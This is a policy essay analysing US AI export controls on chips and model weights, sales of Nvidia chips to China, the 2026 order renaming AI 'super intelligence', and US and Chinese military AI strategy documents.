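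It helps to compare these quantities with $10^{26}$ operations, the amount of training at which the rule began to treat a model as sensitive. An H100 does perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so the time needed with $n$ chips is roughly

$$\frac{10^{26}}{n \times 4 \times 10^{14}}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Training a frontier model with 1,700 chips would take more than four and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then. With 50,000 chips in one place, it would take about two months. The small exemption was therefore harmless from the bureau's point of view, but a country that concentrated its whole allocation could have trained a frontier model.

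Data center operators could get larger allowances by applying to become validated users, which meant accepting inspections, physical security like that of an armed facility, and a ban on training the most sensitive models outside the allied group without permission. According to Gibson Dunn, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits for validated companies from the middle group so that their clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. This is one of the few places where an American document gives a lead in months. It is also the kind of sliding scale Sullivan had rejected for China. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in which the bureau answers companies' questions, likewise describes the risk as the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time".

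Allied companies with worldwide permission had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States. These limits suggest that the main prize was a lead in frontier capability, with the computers that produce it located in the United States and allied countries. Gibson Dunn also saw a bid for influence, because the security conditions would push countries in the middle group toward American standards and away from Chinese equipment. The Biden administration was therefore also trying to build an ecosystem, though by rationing access to it.

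### How an open model could end the control on a closed one

The Framework was the first US export rule to cover the weights of general AI models. A company needed a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations to any other country. An exception let companies from allied countries receive these weights without a license, sometimes at sites outside those countries if security was good enough. The bureau would refuse licenses for other recipients by default. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers produced with controlled American chips.

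WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes three exclusions. The first covered published weights. The second covered closed models that a company built by further training a published one, if the added training was no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The third covered closed models less powerful than the best published model.

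The regulation defines the last exclusion more exactly. Officials would take the most advanced published model, judged by its average on widely used benchmarks, and ask how many operations a developer needs to train a model that capable. If $C$ is the number of operations behind a closed model and $C_{\text{open}}$ is the number needed to match the best open one, the rule covered the closed model only if

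$$C \ge \max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}\right).$$

If a company published a model that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and no one knew how to match it with fewer, a closed model that took $2 \times 10^{26}$ would no longer have needed a license. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says the scale could "float upwards" with published models. Developers could judge for themselves whether a model qualified, or ask the bureau to decide.

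This provision shows that the bureau thought a closed model was worth protecting only for what it could do beyond the best model anyone could download. In the simple contest described earlier, the loser gets the abilities of the best open model anyway, so withholding a weaker closed model doesn't widen the gap between winning and losing. Export law already contained a similar idea, called foreign availability, under which controls make little sense for goods that a rival can easily get elsewhere. The Framework applied this idea automatically and regardless of the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could have lifted American controls on weaker American closed models by releasing a better open model.

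But the exclusion measured a model's capability by the number of operations used to train it, so it didn't account for differences in efficiency. If a developer published a frontier-level open model trained with only $10^{25}$ operations, then on a literal reading $C_{\text{open}}$ would also be $10^{25}$, and the threshold for closed models would stay at $10^{26}$. A company that had used ten times as much computing power to reach the same capability would still need a license for its weights, even though equally capable weights were publicly available. The rule worked best if open developers used as much computing power as closed ones to catch up. A week later, DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese open model that came close to the American frontier, suggested that some would use less.

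The rule's security requirements also made an exception for publication. To protect controlled weights from theft, a validated data center had to keep them on dedicated devices, limit how fast data could leave each connection, and have no windows near its servers. But the requirements end with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of them prevents anyone from publishing weights, data or code.

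*The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's explanation that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks", and argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. This criticism is overstated if the purpose was to keep a lead over China, because a company that has spent a fortune on a closed model rarely wants to publish it, and Beijing would be more likely to get it through theft or a quiet transfer. The criticism is much more convincing when applied to the bureau's warning about amateurs and biological weapons, because amateurs are more likely to download an open model than to steal a closed one. The contradiction had few consequences at the time, since the bureau believed that no existing model had reached the threshold, but by writing "currently" the bureau left room to decide differently later.

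No company had to comply with the control on weights. Two days before the main requirements were due to take effect in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework. The bureau's reasons, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, were that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and that a simpler one would ensure "American AI dominance". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the Framework and promised to formalize the rescission later.

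The older limits on chips for China remained. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that, on the same day, the bureau also issued guidance that could require licenses for some AI-related transactions. But the new administration viewed the middle group differently. The Biden administration had treated data centers in countries such as India as places from which technology might leak, while the new administration saw them as customers that might otherwise buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

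### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The administration then extended this commercial argument to China. In April 2025 it had told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a license, which stopped sales. In July it reversed that decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He stressed that the H20 was well below Nvidia's best. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

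Lutnick applies the ecosystem argument to a rival. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to move their programs to Huawei's, and their engineers will find and fix the faults that make Huawei's software less attractive. Huawei will also earn money to spend on better chips. If they can buy from Nvidia, fewer of them will switch, and China's chip industry will grow more slowly. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes a version of this argument to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would make the sales. Huang says controls shut American companies out of a huge market and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

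The prize here is market share, specifically China's dependence on American chips. This reverses Sullivan's policy, which rested on the view that chips in Chinese data centers reduced the American lead. Officials did not openly abandon that earlier reason. About a week after the H20 decision, the AI Action Plan called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has a TPP score over six times that of the H20, and that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. A Commerce rule in January 2026 set the conditions for these sales. The bureau would consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming denial, for chips with performance up to somewhat above the H200's. The seller had to show that American customers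 had enough supply and that China would receive no more than half as much of the product's computing power as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips first, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and keep the chips from military users. The government could collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing.

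The cap and the Blackwell ban keep an American lead, so the January rule combines two prizes, that lead and Chinese dependence on American chips. The rule is meant to leave China with chips that are worse than America's but good enough that Chinese developers prefer them to Huawei's. This is close to the sliding scale used before 2022. Whether it can work depends on how far Nvidia's older chips are ahead of Huawei's newest. If the gap is large, even an H200 greatly increases what Chinese laboratories can do, but if it is small, buyers have less reason to become dependent. The 25 percent share adds revenue as a motive, which has no clear connection with either prize.

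Critics of the sales reply that China gets the computing power at once, while the dependence is uncertain. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wants strict controls on chips for both training and running models, SiliconANGLE reports. His commercial interest is as large as Huang's, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from such controls. The critics still have grounds to doubt the dependence, because Washington can't switch off a chip after the sale. It can block the next sale, but China's government knows this and has been paying for domestic chips because Washington has blocked sales before.

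Beijing's behavior is the best evidence so far. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In May 2026, CSIS found that Commerce had reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers for the H200, but that no chips had reportedly arrived because of Communist Party restrictions on purchases. This lends some support to Huang's premise, since China's leaders would have less reason to limit imports of a superior chip if they didn't expect those imports to hurt domestic suppliers. But the policy may still fail, because Chinese developers can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let them buy.

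Open models also complicate the dependence argument. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips and publish the weights, and users in Brazil or Indonesia can then run it on any company's hardware. American chips would have helped a Chinese model win users from American models. Sacks measures victory by the share of the world using the American stack, which leaves unclear how to count a Chinese model trained on American chips.

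### Two withdrawn models and the chips that Chinese companies rent

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls directly to AI models, in a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Both models became available again on July 1.

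An order to a single company doesn't come with the long public preamble of a regulation, so there is little public explanation for this one. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* places it in a broader shift from an "innovation first" policy to a more reactive one, as officials grew more worried about cybersecurity and national security risks from frontier AI. A concern about hacking would help explain the order, because a bank's defenders need time to fix weaknesses before many people have a tool that finds them, and an attacker in Canada can do as much damage as one in China.

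The order still went further than the earlier Framework. Biden's rule had controlled the transfer of model weights, and its conditions for validated data centers stated that giving customers online access to models was "not prohibited". Anthropic had not shared its weights, but Commerce treated use of the model through a service as an export. That reading of the law is disputable because the user never receives the model.

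The prize is hard to identify because a ban on use by every foreigner, including allies, protects a capability but gives up customers, and market share was supposed to be the administration's main concern. Foreign companies also learned that an American supplier might have to cut them off overnight. Some probably took this as a reason to keep an open model in reserve, since a copy on their own machines would have kept working. At the time, the administration was willing to license H200s for Chinese companies, so a firm in Shenzhen could in principle receive thousands of chips to develop a rival to Fable 5 while an engineer in Germany could not use the model. The two policies are consistent only if the danger from one very capable model in June 2026 was unusual enough to override the administration's normal preference for sales.

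The most recent change concerns rented chips. A Chinese laboratory can use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without importing any. Officials had noticed this before 2025, and the Framework would have made foreign data centers agree not to rent chips to companies from embargoed countries for training the most advanced models. A year and a half after the administration dropped the Framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought back part of the idea in a November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. As its title indicates, the rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips they can't freely buy. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

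This is the capability argument again, and it conflicts with the dependence argument. A customer who rents chips is more dependent than one who buys them, because the owner can end the rental, while a purchased chip keeps working for years. If Washington mainly wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, rented Nvidia chips would be close to ideal. The new rule suggests that the administration cares more about limiting Chinese companies' computing power than about keeping them dependent, at least when the two goals conflict.

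### Whether it makes sense to control chips and leave weights free

Throughout these changes, American export rules have restricted chips but not published model weights. This may look inconsistent, because a Chinese company that can't get the chips to train a frontier model can still download a finished one.

The best argument for controlling chips even when model weights are free is that weights are useful only in proportion to the computing power available to run them. Suppose that one server with eight advanced chips can run 100 copies of an AI agent. A laboratory with ten servers can then run 1,000 agents, while a country with 100,000 servers can run ten million, even if both use the same free model. When the prize depends on how much work AI does, as it does for productivity or AI-assisted research, a country with more chips keeps most of its advantage after everyone has the weights.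 Chips are also easier to restrict than files because they are physical goods from a few factories, and a buyer needs tens of thousands of them to train a large model. Khawam similarly argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still reduce the risks at the right chokepoints.

Computing power also affects which models will exist to be published next year. Chinese laboratories produce many of the strongest open models, and fewer chips should mean weaker or later ones. Amodei's position rests partly on this. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Besides chip controls he favors action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and safety tests for powerful models whether open or closed. (Some officials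 have gone further and raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese open-model developers.)

How well this argument works depends on the reason for the control, and it works poorly for weapons of mass destruction. Someone who wants help with one pathogen needs only one copy of a capable model, which a handful of chips can run. Chip controls can't keep so few chips out of a country, let alone away from a criminal group inside the United States. The argument partly holds for cyberattacks, because one copy may find a serious flaw but a large attack on many targets uses more computing power.

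The argument is stronger for the military prize, but still incomplete. An army that runs models on every drone and in every headquarters needs many chips, although the chips in a drone are small and China can make them. Controls that score chips by calculation speed restrict training most, whereas running a large model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has a sixth of the H200's TPP score but more than four-fifths of its memory speed. A Chinese company with H20s and another developer's open-weight model could therefore serve far more users than one would expect from the chips' TPP score.

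Distillation also weakens the argument, because it lets a laboratory gain some of a rival's ability with less computing power than it would need to discover the same methods alone. CSIS measures the American lead in frontier models in "mere months". Chip controls may still have helped, since the lead might have been shorter without them, and comparing the two countries' best models doesn't show how many copies each can run. But such a short lead reduces the value of guarding closed weights, because it could end before the US military has finished certifying the better system.

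Openly releasing model weights is therefore compatible with chip controls if Washington wants to do more in total with AI than China, but harder to defend if it wants to be the only one with a particular ability. The Framework allowed for open release by controlling only closed models more advanced than the best open one, but it offered no plan in case the best open model might itself be dangerous.

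## The 2026 "super intelligence" order and earlier US texts on general AI

General AI is the clearest example of an ability that a government might want to have alone. If the United States wanted to be the only country with it, letting companies publish the weights of their strongest models would make little sense, whatever its policy on chips. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", wording that suggests the government wants something of the kind. Earlier official texts had described something close to general AI without using that name.

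### Two texts from late 2024

President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, directing the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments with security work. Such a memorandum binds them much as an executive order does, and a later president can withdraw it. Biden's memorandum concentrated on frontier models and set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to shape international rules for it.

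The memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, with the developers' agreement, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also directed intelligence agencies to treat rivals' operations against American AI companies as a top priority. The memorandum anticipated more capable and more general models, and aimed for America to have the best ones at every stage. But it didn't name general AI as a goal or set aside money to build it. The prize in the memorandum is a lead that the country has to keep renewing, much like the lead in chips that Sullivan had described in 2022.

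Biden's 2023 AI order had called for the memorandum. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office and soon had his advisers review what agencies had done under it. In June 2025, his Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further than Biden. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who advise Congress on China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach general AI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the necessary supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

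The Commission's recommendation is the plainest official American statement that general AI is the prize, but its definition of general AI is less clear. The definition covers systems that are at least as good as humans in every kind of thinking, but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. Someone would have to decide when a general AI program had finished, whereas the Manhattan Project's physicists could judge their success by whether a bomb exploded. The recommendation also doesn't explain what America would do with general AI or how soon China might catch up.

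The Commission can only advise, and Congress has not created the program. Congress took a smaller step in the defense law for fiscal 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study how advanced AI, including general AI, might develop and how the armed forces should respond. A government might want to prepare in this way even if it expected a private company or a rival to build general AI first.

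### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission's report, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. The executive order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (EO 14363, November 24, 2025; Federal Register, 2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in the development of AI, but the work it sets out is using AI in research.

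The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, a model proposes an experiment, such as a recipe for a battery material. A laboratory, ideally a robotic one, makes and tests the material, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next recipe. Researchers can test many more candidates this way than by hand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis'*, the Energy Department had 120 days to catalog suitable datasets. The administration expected national security to benefit from faster work on advanced materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy.

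The Energy Department said its goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within a decade. This is one of the few numerical targets in American AI texts, though scientists have no agreed way to measure it. The target is also low for anyone who expects general AI, because thousands of copies of a system as good as the best human researchers should do much more than double the output of science. Officials who thought such a system was coming within ten years would probably have chosen a higher target.

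The department's first funding for the Genesis Mission, announced in December 2025, was also modest, at a little over $320 million. One of the largest cloud companies was then spending about that much on capital projects each day. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or tens of billions in today's money. The sum is too small for the Genesis Mission to be the program the Commission wanted. Washington may still care about general AI, though, because companies pay for most frontier training.

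Open models do little to reduce the value of the prize in Genesis. If someone publishes a model that is good at planning experiments, Chinese laboratories can download it, but they still won't have the Energy Department's supercomputers or its unpublished data. The ordinary practice of publishing scientific results does reduce America's advantage here.

### What the order of September 29, 2026 requires

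Trump announced the new name at the UN General Assembly on September 22. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He complained that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order mentions no other consultation.

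A week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in such settings, according to wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives keep their wording, as do statutes, which only Congress can change.

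Nearly all of these duties concern words, but according to Mills (2026) in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, the order also directs agencies to focus on expanding applications that strengthen the economy and improve Americans' lives. This describes adoption, the prize that depends least on being first to build a new kind of machine.

Trump's stated reason is that the technology has outgrown a name some 70 years old. (The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.) The order says that today's frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and almost every other field. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes a similar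 point, which Stanciuc summarizes as a complaint that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

These reasons describe tools that help people do more. But as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, researchers already used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which would not depend on human ingenuity for their results. Apart from its impressive sound, there was little reason to choose the term for AI that amplifies people's abilities.

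Trump justified the name "super intelligence" (SI) by pointing to the most advanced systems, but its legal definition is broader. For now, SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Trump's order of January 2025 used the same definition, from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, and it is probably broad enough to include ordinary software such as a spam filter.

Agencies quickly began to comply. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, announced that it was updating its communications. But the menu on the White House web page for the fact sheet still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities.

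### The legal definition that has not appeared

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress. He also had to recommend whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and which other laws would need to change. The deadline was November 28, but no definition had become public by December 5. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, but the existing definition will apply until Congress passes a new one.

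His choice could settle much of the argument about what the new name means. If he keeps the current definition and changes only the term, SI will mean the same thing as AI. If he limits SI to frontier systems, Congress will have to decide what happens to existing programs for AI in general. Wiley names the CHIPS and Science Act and several research authorizations among the laws involved. If he reserves SI for systems beyond human ability, most of the government's "SI" programs will fall outside the definition, but America's race will finally have something like a defined endpoint.

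The last option seems least likely. Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech, he said that advances in SI would bring economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, argued against new international governance structures, and described efforts to promote American technology abroad. A country could achieve all of this without a machine that is smarter than people.

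*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in Congress, uses nearly the same word for something it would outlaw, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate its prohibitions. Its definition covers any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part describes what most researchers would call general AI. In Washington, the term can therefore refer to a spam filter, a machine as capable as a person, or one that could disempower humanity, depending on the document.

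### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the order, six technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, Meta's Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and xAI's Elon Musk. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as separate from the order, and the two have little in common apart from the name. According to Mills, the companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, including monitoring and procedures for fixing problems. They also agreed to independent assessments and board oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. No one can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

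The accord treats frontier models as products that could cause harm. In it, the companies did not promise to build anything or to reach a capability before China, and only the remarks around it refer to a race. Amodei told reporters that "we can win and we can win safely", but did not say what winning would mean. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

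The commitments also suit closed models better than open ones. A company can monitor its own service and repair a model that proves dangerous, but it can't do either for copies others have downloaded. Most of the useful checks on an open model therefore have to happen before release.

A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. Its four leaders report to him and his chief of staff. *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) lists them as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent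 will take part.

Trump tasked the Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It will also handle relations with consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Despite its name, it is a coordinating committee, and Trump's announcement, as Gulf News reported it, gave it no money or computers. He also did not include the energy secretary among its leaders, although the Energy Department has the supercomputers and runs the Genesis Mission. This suggests that the government is not preparing to build superintelligence itself, since it would surely want that department involved if it were.

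However, putting Clayton, the intelligence chief, in charge suggests that the White House sees frontier AI mainly as a security matter. After the meeting with the executives, Clayton said that leading in AI was "the most important thing for national security". He used the term "AI" on the same day that the president told the executive branch to stop using it.

### The same sentences with a new noun

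The closest comparison of the government's language before and after the renaming comes from its websites. Earlier in 2026, the page *AI Action Plan* on ai.gov summarized the administration's case in two sentences, the first about a race for dominance and the second about what the winner would get. By October, the page had the same sentences with "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms. A new site, si.gov, has a looser version under the title *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

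| Text | What the race is for | Who wins | What the winner gets, besides setting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance in AI | Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem | "Broad economic and military benefits" |
| ai.gov, before the renaming | Global dominance in AI | Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem | "Broad economic and security benefits" |
| ai.gov, October 2026 | Global dominance in super intelligence | Whoever has the largest SI ecosystem | Economic and security benefits |
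| si.gov, October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" | Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem | "Economic and security rewards" |

The ai.gov text reads as though someone replaced one term with another and left the rest unchanged. If the prize had changed from a large ecosystem to a machine beyond human ability, the second sentence should have changed too, because the company that owns the first superintelligence might have very few of the users and developers that make an ecosystem large.

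The change from "military" to "security" came before the renaming, so the order can't explain it. "Security" also covers protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers, a benefit that allies can share. Perhaps officials wanted a gentler phrase for the public. One word on a website is weak evidence that the government has given up a military prize, especially given what Clayton, its intelligence chief, has said.

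The headline on si.gov describes America as being in a race "for" super intelligence, which makes it sound like an object that one country will get first. But the next passage returns to ecosystems, and the programs below it are familiar, including faster permits for data centers and the export of the American technology stack, now called the "SI stack". The site describes Genesis as the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, with 15 federal agencies taking part. Much of the rest is about schools, including a Presidential SI Challenge for students and teachers. The site also quotes Trump's claim that the United States "is the Leader in SI", which makes sense if SI is another name for AI but would be odd if it meant a machine that nobody has claimed to have.

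### Whether the prize changed with the name

Most of the evidence suggests that the prize is the same under a new label. The definition is unchanged, the programs are old ones with new names, and officials still promise growth, discovery and exports. One aim of a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity is "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). Trump used the same formula in January 2025, and ai.gov now uses it with a different noun.

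Domestic politics explains the order's timing better than a new strategy does. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", which fits Trump's own complaint that the old name sounded fake. The new name was still a strange choice for a government hoping to calm people, because those who most want to stop AI development had been using it as a warning for years.

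There is some evidence for a more decisive prize. Trump says AI may be the biggest thing there has ever been, and in announcing the Force he wrote that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The export restrictions that Commerce placed on Anthropic's models in June also look like an attempt to protect an exceptional capability, but they came three months before the renaming and lasted less than three weeks. A person can also believe that AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution and still think the winner will be whoever sells and uses the most of it, which is roughly how Britain led the Industrial Revolution.

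The Chinese commentator Mei Yang takes the renaming more seriously in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'") (2026). Mei accepts that today's models are well short of superintelligence and that the order keeps the old definition, but thinks the renaming matters politically, as a sign that Washington is moving AI from commercial innovation into national strategy and intends to organize the competition as a state project. Mei compares the Force to the Chinese government's leading groups, in which a senior figure takes charge of a national task and draws on whatever departments it needs. Mei also sees a bargain with the technology companies, which adopt the president's vocabulary and hope for support and lighter regulation in return. Huang, for instance, now calls data centers "Super Intelligence factories".

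Mei's account of the companies' motives is persuasive, but the argument about the new term is less so. The order puts spam filters, chatbots and any future superhuman system under one name. This contradicts Mei's view that the term lets America keep "artificial intelligence" for the industry it wants to speed up and use "super intelligence" for future dangers that it will govern separately. If anything, the shared name makes it harder to regulate the dangerous systems without seeming to regulate the rest.

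An editor's note to the essay concludes that the advantage will go to whoever first turns a lead in intelligence into national strategic capability, which implies that reaching superintelligence first would not be enough to win. The essay is commentary from a policy outlet, *Greater Bay Area Review*, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. But it shows that at least one informed Chinese reader was not misled by the label and still concluded that the United States was becoming more determined.

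A label can affect the race even if the government that chose it means nothing by it. Suppose Washington knows that it only changed the name, but Beijing takes the phrase "race for Super Intelligence" literally and decides that losing would be a catastrophe. If Beijing then sees twice as large a gap between winning and losing as Washington does, China would spend twice as much as the United States in the simple contest described at the start. This may never happen, because Chinese officials can read the statutory definition. The two governments also named their talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, so the Chinese side has had a chance to ask what the Americans mean by the term.

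The two possible meanings of "super intelligence" have opposite consequences for open models. The definition now in force covers even small open models that anyone, including the Chinese military, can download and run on a laptop. Under that definition, there is no exclusive capability to protect, and a widely used American open model helps to build the largest ecosystem. The AI Action Plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. Officials could hardly keep that policy if they meant the word as researchers do, because publishing the weights of the first superintelligence would give it to every government with enough chips to run it.

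## What the two militaries' documents say AI is for

American and Chinese military texts both treat AI as a technology that will shape future wars, but they hardly mention published model weights. Most of their plans concern how quickly AI reaches soldiers and what data and weapons soldiers can connect it to. One might expect more attention to open models, because military advantage exists only relative to an opponent, so open models seem more likely to erode it than to erode any other prize of the AI race.

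### Balance or dominance

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is the broadest of the American texts, covering all of foreign policy. One of the five core interests abroad that it lists is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". This is the same ecosystem prize as in the AI Action Plan. Military AI comes up later, in the chapter on Asia, where the White House names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that "will decide the future of military power" and calls for research to keep America ahead. But a heading in the same chapter is "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes", and the White House argues that economic and technological preeminence is the surest way to prevent a large war. On this view, a strong AI industry deters China partly by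 making America richer.

Congress also requires a defense strategy every four years. Secretary Pete Hegseth released the current one, the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), on January 23. (Trump renamed the Defense Department by executive order, but its legal name has not changed.) One sentence in the strategy includes AI among the new technologies that should help American factories produce more weapons. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the word "technology" appears only in that sentence, whereas the 2022 strategy referred to technology more than 70 times and the 2018 strategy more than 20 times.

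The defense strategy from Hegseth's department also sets a modest goal. It aims "not to dominate China" but to stop anyone from dominating the United States or its allies. In principle, China could have the same security at the same time, so both countries could win this prize.

Two weeks earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo with a very different tone. It set out the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and only one country can have dominance. The two aims are compatible if the department thinks it needs much better AI than China's to block an attack on Taiwan. But planners in Beijing would have trouble telling whether that AI was meant for defense, because it would also be useful for an attack.

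### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The memo calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", so Hegseth has no finish line in mind. He wants an "AI-first" force and starts with seven projects, each under a single leader who reports progress every month:

- Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)
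- Ender's Foundry builds AI-assisted simulations.
- Open Arsenal, which has nothing to do with open models, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memo doesn't explain.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models.
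- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project had six months to give its first demonstration. Every military service and command had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these. The department's AI office must measure how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Hegseth says whether a system keeps its funding should depend mainly on these measurements. The memo is therefore more specific about success than the AI Action Plan, which sets no targets. However, meeting every deadline would not guarantee that an American unit could defeat a Chinese unit that had improved more.

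Hegseth mainly expects advantage to come from faster fielding. He writes that "speed wins" and calls adoption rates and cycle times "decisive variables". He also lists "model innovation" among America's advantages, along with computing power, capital markets, entrepreneurs and operational data from two decades of war. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a main criterion for future purchases. The memo contains no proposal for a secret military model better than anything on the market.

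A simple calculation shows why the 30-day rule could matter more than a lead in models. Let $g$ be the number of months by which American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, and let $d_{\text{US}}$ and $d_{\text{CN}}$ be the months each military needs to put a finished model into use. The American lead in the field is then

$$g + d_{\text{CN}} - d_{\text{US}}.$$

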